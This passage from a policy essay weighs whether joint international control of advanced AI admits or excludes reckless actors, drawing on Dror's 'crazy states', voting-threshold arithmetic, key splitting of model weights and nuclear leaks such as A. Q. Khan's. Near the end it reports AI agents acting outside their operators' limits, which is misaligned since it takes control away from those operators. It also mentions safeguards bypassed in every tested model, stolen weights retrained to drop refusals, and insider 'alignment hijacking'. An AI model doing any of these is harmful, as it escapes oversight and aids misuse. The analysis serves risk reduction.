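Some writers fear that a whole state could behave like Aum. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, analysed this possibility in *Crazy States* (1971). A fully "crazy" state in his sense has very aggressive aims towards others, will accept heavy losses and great risks to pursue them, and considers itself above ordinary rules of conduct. It also chooses its means logically and has the resources to act abroad. Dror thought strategists too readily assumed that their opponents resembled them. He also applied the concept of a "crazy" state to groups other than states.

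Such a state would be dangerous because it was competent. A threat to kill its people might not restrain it, though it could still decide not to attack if a strong defence made it expect to fail. Nazi Germany is probably the closest modern example. Dror's concept covers a case that Waltz's argument does not, since we can infer little from the caution of Amin and Qaddafi about a leader who would sacrifice his country for a cause.

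The label is also easy to misuse. In 1963 an American official could have quoted Mao on nuclear war to make a plausible case that China was a crazy state. Suppose two of 100 hostile governments fit Dror's description. If analysts correctly identify both but wrongly include 10% of the others, they will label about 12 governments crazy, about ten of which threats could restrain. A policy of attacking every state with that label would start several unnecessary wars. How a government acted when it stood to lose more, which Waltz asked about Amin, is better evidence than its speeches.

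### Threats, barriers and internal checks

Even perfect threats would not reduce some of these dangers. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1% from a state's calculated attack, 0.5% from an accident and 0.5% from a sect that wants one, a threat that prevented every calculated attack would still leave a 1% chance each year. To reduce that remaining risk, governments would have to keep the technology away from the sect, and developers would need safeguards against their own mistakes.

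Some safeguards also weaken threats. Slower retaliation gives a government more time to discover that an alarm is false, but it may deter rivals less than the ability to retaliate within minutes. Requiring a second official to approve every order protects against a leader's rage or an insider acting alone, but a rival might hope that the official would refuse a justified order too.

Denying access to the wrong actor can also do harm. Bombing China's nuclear sites in 1963 might have started a war with a state that deterrence could restrain. Stopping a group like Aum early is much easier to justify, because it does not govern a country and has already broken the law.

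Such a group is hard to identify in time. *The Shattered Leviathan* considers monitoring what people ask AI systems and vetting the beliefs of those who oversee them, but accepts that both could lead towards authoritarian rule. Many Aum members were respected professionals, so vetting might have missed them. Locks on model weights and rules requiring two people to approve a dangerous action are less intrusive and do not require anyone to decide who is irrational.

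## Whether joint control admits reckless actors or shuts them out

Joint control would involve more governments and more staff than one national project, and critics expect that threats could not restrain some of them. The added danger depends on what each participant could do without the others' help.

### Six routes to the technology

The table compares one national project and two rival national projects with a joint laboratory that has a monopoly, the design that raises this worry most. "Reckless" covers anyone who would use the system in a way that risks catastrophe, for any of the reasons in the previous section.

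| Route | Compared with a single controller | Compared with two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A reckless government has a vote | Wider if one member can act alone, narrower if several must agree | The same |
| A member state gets a reckless leader | Narrower, unless that state can outvote or overpower the others | Narrower, on the same condition |
| An insider copies or alters the system | Wider, because more people have access | Wider if its staff outnumber those of both rivals |
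| A thief breaks into the store of model weights | Wider if several members hold full copies | Narrower if one guarded copy replaces two |
| An outside project works in secret | Narrower, because more states watch for it | Probably narrower, though staff may take knowledge home |
| Someone publishes the weights or methods | Narrower if several members must approve | Narrower, because neither rival can publish alone |

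Countries that found a joint laboratory can choose their partners, but not who later governs them. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would let members reject an applicant, but it has no procedure for expelling a founder whose government becomes dangerous. The other members would have to rely on the voting rules and on agreed limits on what the AI may be built to do, such as a ban on making it loyal to any one country or person.

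Joint control most clearly increases risk when it comes to theft by insiders. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them each year (an invented figure). A national project with 1,000 such people has a 9.5% chance of losing its weights in a year, and with two such rival projects, the chance that at least one loses them is 18%. For a joint laboratory with 3,000 people, the chance is 26%. But these figures assume that one person can take the weights alone. If it takes two, the chance that the laboratory employs at least two willing thieves is below 4%, and they would still have to find each other.

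An insider might also change what the AI aims at, which *The Shattered Leviathan* calls alignment hijacking. The essay suggests keeping a copy of the rules that govern a system offline, where nobody can alter it, and regularly checking working systems against it. A joint laboratory may have an advantage here, because members who distrust one another have good reason to check one another's changes.

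The risk of theft by outsiders probably depends more on the number of copies of the weights than on the number of members. If each full copy has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is 5% with one copy, 10% with two and 37% with nine. The risk also depends on how well each copy is protected. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep weights from well-resourced states without government help. That favours a government-backed project over private companies, whether one state runs it or several. Forethought expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to protect, but expects security to get harder as more countries take part.

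### How many members must agree

Decision rules have a much larger effect than the number of members. Suppose that each controller has a 2% chance of turning reckless in a given period. If *k* of *n* members must agree before anyone can use the system, the chance that enough of them are reckless is the sum of

C(*n*, *i*) × 0.02^*i* × 0.98^(*n* − *i*)

for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from *n*. This assumes that each turns reckless independently of the others.

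The last column of the next table does not rely on that assumption. In 1% of periods, an event such as a war scare or a false report that an enemy is about to win affects every controller at once, and each controller then has a 50% chance of turning reckless. In all other periods the chance is about 1.5%, so the average is still 2%.

| Who can start a reckless use | Independent chances | With a common cause |
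|---|---|---|
| One controller | 2% | 2% |
| Either of two rivals | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Any one of nine members | 16.6% | 13.7% |
| Any two of nine together | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Any five of nine together | About 1 in 2.7 million | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| Any six of nine together | About 1 in 200 million | 0.25%, or 1 in 400 |

A body in which any member can act alone is eight times as dangerous as a single controller, so the critics are right about that arrangement. They are wrong about a body in which five members must agree, which is safer than a single controller even with a common cause. But the common cause raises the risk from that body more than ten-thousandfold, so the tiny figures in the middle column are not reassuring, because they leave it out.

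A varied membership can also be worth more than a large one. Nine allies who read the same intelligence reports may all make the same mistake. Adding China would make shared mistakes less likely, though the other members would then worry about theft by China.

The first row still applies to ordinary decisions in Forethought's plan, because of the American majority.

A captured monopoly can also do more harm than a reckless rival, because nobody outside it has a comparable system with which to resist. Suppose a reckless rival does 30 units of harm and a captured monopoly does 100. With the common cause included, the expected harm is 2.0 for a single controller, 1.1 for two rivals, 1.7 for nine members if two must agree, and 0.5 for nine members if five must agree. Joint control is then safer than rivalry if five members must agree, but more dangerous if only two must. If a captured monopoly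 did more than about seven times the harm of a reckless rival, rivalry would be safer even than joint control requiring five members to agree.

However, a rival can restrain only someone it can fight or frighten. It would do little to stop a sect that wanted a disaster and needed the system only once. The comparison also leaves out wars between two rivals who are not reckless.

### Careful members can make the same mistake

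Giving many members the power to act alone is dangerous even if all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates, with some honest error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The member with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, so the group acts too often, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

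In their model, the step has a true value *V*, and each member's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of *N* members wrongly thinks a harmful step is worthwhile is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one member acting alone takes the harmful step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% with four members and 79% with nine. If five of the nine must agree, the chance of the harmful step falls to 0.7%.

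Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the American magazine *The Progressive*, which worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Probably only four governments had known the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so their motives were not reckless in any ordinary sense.

Members could reduce the problem by taking it into account when they decide. If only one of nine governments wants to release a model, the other eight opinions are evidence that it is wrong. In one version of the mathematical model, a member should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when two members can act, and above 1 when four can. A cabinet seems unlikely to do this calculation. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), also suggests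 that members defer to an institution that decides for the group, an idea it summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought". A joint authority with a binding vote would be such an institution.

The model also works in reverse. If every member must approve, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group acts too rarely. If a step has a value of +1, each member would wrongly oppose it 16% of the time, so requiring unanimity among nine members would block it 79% of the time. Requiring only five approvals would block it 0.7% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council veto as a real case of one member blocking the rest, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement.

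*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that unilateral action is a problem, pointing out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their rule of conformity. People who ignored a cautious majority have often been right. That is a good argument for letting scientists and companies act freely when a mistake is small or easy to reverse, but a weaker one for letting one of nine governments release a nuclear-scale system, because nobody can recall the weights.

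### Divided weights and shut-down switches

Under Forethought's design, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founding members, at least six of which would have to cooperate to decrypt them. But the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, apparently so that any one of them could stop the project.

Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and splitting the key among the members, using a method named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The project picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each member a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but countless lines pass through a single point, each crossing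 the axis at a different number. To require six members, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a special arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key.

The divided key protects the weights in storage. To run the system, the members have to decrypt the weights inside a data centre, and whoever controls that building might copy them or keep the system running. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A thief would also ignore the nine pieces and attack a working data centre. Chips that keep weights encrypted outside the processor would help if every founder trusted the chips' designer. Without such trusted chips, the divided key gives members a say over when the system starts but little control afterwards, which is presumably why the design also has switches.

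Suppose the United States began to misuse the system, and each of the eight allies had a 50% chance of noticing in time and being willing to use its switch. There would be a 99.6% chance that at least one ally would use it. But a reckless member could also use its switch. If each of the nine members has a 2% chance of turning reckless, there is a 16.6% chance that at least one shuts down a project that should have continued, as the earlier table shows.

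Requiring two members to use the switch together would be a better compromise. The chance of a wrongful shutdown would fall from 16.6% to 1.3%, while the chance of stopping American misuse would fall only from 99.6% to 96.5%. These figures assume that each member decides independently. If Washington could pressure all its allies at once, the two-member rule would lose more of its value as a check.

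A wrongful shutdown could do harm even if the project could start again, because the members might need the system in the meantime to repair a flaw in deployed copies, answer a cyberattack or keep ahead of a secret outside project. If each of nine members independently had a 10% chance of refusing to approve such an action, a unanimity rule would block it 61% of the time, while a rule requiring six approvals would block it less than 1% of the time. A single veto therefore blocks necessary uses as well as reckless ones. Baruch objected to the Soviet veto in 1946 because it could block necessary action.

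Forethought also describes a version that Washington might accept more easily, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would limit the damage one reckless ally could do. But the eight allies together could not stop the American half of the project, so they would lose most of their protection against the United States, the member best able to misuse the project.

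### Nuclear sharing and its leaks

The United States first tried to keep its atomic technology secret, but changed course after other countries developed their own. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech as a move from total secrecy to selective secrecy and control through cooperation. A 1954 law allowed the United States to transfer equipment, material and knowledge, under controls, to countries that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

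Some of this help ended up in weapons programmes. The Transnational Institute, a research organisation in Amsterdam, notes that more than a hundred Pakistani scientists trained in the United States under the programme. One of them later ran Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and its work on nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first bomb in a research reactor that Canada supplied. Both countries might have built bombs anyway, and Pakistan got more direct help from China.

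Under Atoms for Peace, suppliers gave each country its own reactors and experts in return for promises. Countries did not control the reactors jointly by vote, and suppliers could not shut the reactors down if a country broke its promises. The closest equivalent for AI would be giving every member a copy of the weights, which would let any of the nine members act alone. Atoms for Peace is therefore poor evidence against a laboratory whose members use the system but never hold a copy.

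Abdul Qadeer Khan's case is a closer test, because he stole from an enterprise that three governments controlled together. Under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly enriched uranium through a company called Urenco. Its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, can produce reactor fuel or bomb material.

*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) recounts how Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972 and within a week had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance. In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

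The three governments had a rule that should have prevented this. According to the energy minister Norman Lamont in Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament, people from other countries could see confidential information only if a joint committee of the three governments agreed. But each government enforced the jointly written security rules on its own. Nobody asked the committee about Khan or told it when he left, and the Dutch authorities did not report the apparent breach until long afterwards.

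The Dutch silence about Khan may have helped Pakistan. By August 1975 Pakistan was seeking inverters, which control centrifuge motors, from a Dutch company. Britain did not restrict their export until November 1978. In Hansard (1979), the MP Tam Dalyell argued that Britain might have acted sooner if the Dutch had told it about Khan. Another MP defended Urenco on the ground that it had never employed him. That was true because Khan worked for a contractor, which shows that a joint project has to check its contractors as carefully as its own staff.

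A national project might not have kept its secrets any better. Soviet spies took secrets from the American bomb project during the Second World War. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had come with the British team, but another, Theodore Hall, was American. The Dutch were careless in letting Khan go free, but according to Laufer, American intelligence officials, who wanted to watch him, also twice persuaded them not to arrest him.

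Khan's later career shows how one theft can spread nuclear technology to several countries. He had built a network to buy parts for Pakistan, and RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes how he then used it to sell nuclear technology for profit. His customers were Iran, Libya and, probably, North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, report that Libya ordered a plant able to make enough material for about ten bombs a year and also received a weapon design. They think Khan wanted money but was also motivated by pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls. He confessed in 2004 after American and British agents exposed the network, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

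Building a working enrichment plant from stolen designs took years, which gave governments time to respond. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for a bomb only in the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. Libya gave up its project in 2003 without getting its plant to work. Someone who stole model weights would need chips and people able to run the model, but would not need a decade of engineering, and could sell a perfect copy the same day.

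Eurodif, a French-led joint enterprise, restricted access more tightly. It enriched uranium only in France and supplied it to the countries that had helped pay for the plant, so these partners got fuel without learning how to enrich uranium themselves. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an international group of experts, judged both Eurodif and Urenco successes.

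Under the Shah, Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif. After the 1979 revolution, France refused to supply the new government with enriched uranium, and the stake had given Iran no technology to make its own. Iran later got centrifuge parts from Khan, whose designs came from Urenco. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without his network. Iran's hostile government therefore gained less from its share in Eurodif than Khan did as an insider at Urenco.

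The AI equivalent of Eurodif would be a laboratory that let members send requests to a system whose weights stayed in one guarded place. Members would depend on the host. France could cut off Iran because the plant was on French soil, and it could have cut off Italy or Spain in the same way. Such a laboratory would be good at keeping the technology from reckless partners but would offer little protection against a reckless host.

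### What access would add

How much these leaks matter depends on what a reckless actor could do with AI. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but kept making technical mistakes, so the most relevant evidence is about whether AI helps people without expertise do difficult laboratory work.

In a randomised trial published in early 2026, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices complete laboratory tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. It assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7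 to 2.6 times.

The results for written work are more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that novices with AI were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure. The two findings are compatible, since a good plan does not give someone the manual skill to carry out an experiment or the ability to notice that it is failing. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither can show that the latest models add little.

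Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 introduced stricter safeguards for new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The UK institute found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, although experts needed more than seven hours to do so for one newer model, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier.

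These safeguards work best while the developer runs the model and can watch for misuse. Someone who steals the weights can run the model unmonitored and retrain it not to refuse harmful requests. A theft from a joint laboratory would therefore be much worse than a reckless member's supervised use of the system. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents also acted outside the limits their operators set, so they could do something dangerous even without a reckless person directing them.

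Reckless actors may not need to steal anything if developers publish the weights of similar models. In late 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that these open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones, while the UK institute cited estimates of four to eight months. These figures average many tests, so an open model may be further behind on the skills that matter for weapons. But if the lag were six months, even a perfectly guarded store would keep a capability from the public for only that long.

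A joint authority could lengthen the lag by limiting what others train. If its laboratory used ten times as much compute as anyone else was allowed, and outsiders' methods became three times as efficient every year, outsiders would match its present system after about two years. If their methods became six times as efficient every year, they would need about 15 months. The limit would have to cover the countries whose companies publish the strongest open models. Many of those companies are Chinese, so Forethought's nine founders could not impose the limit on them without China's agreement.

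A two-year delay would shut out reckless actors only temporarily, but governments could use the time to screen orders for dangerous DNA, stockpile vaccines and repair weak software. Governments would have less time if there were two unrestrained rivals, because either could publish. A single controller could also delay publication at home, but would find it harder to persuade other countries to restrict their companies for its benefit.
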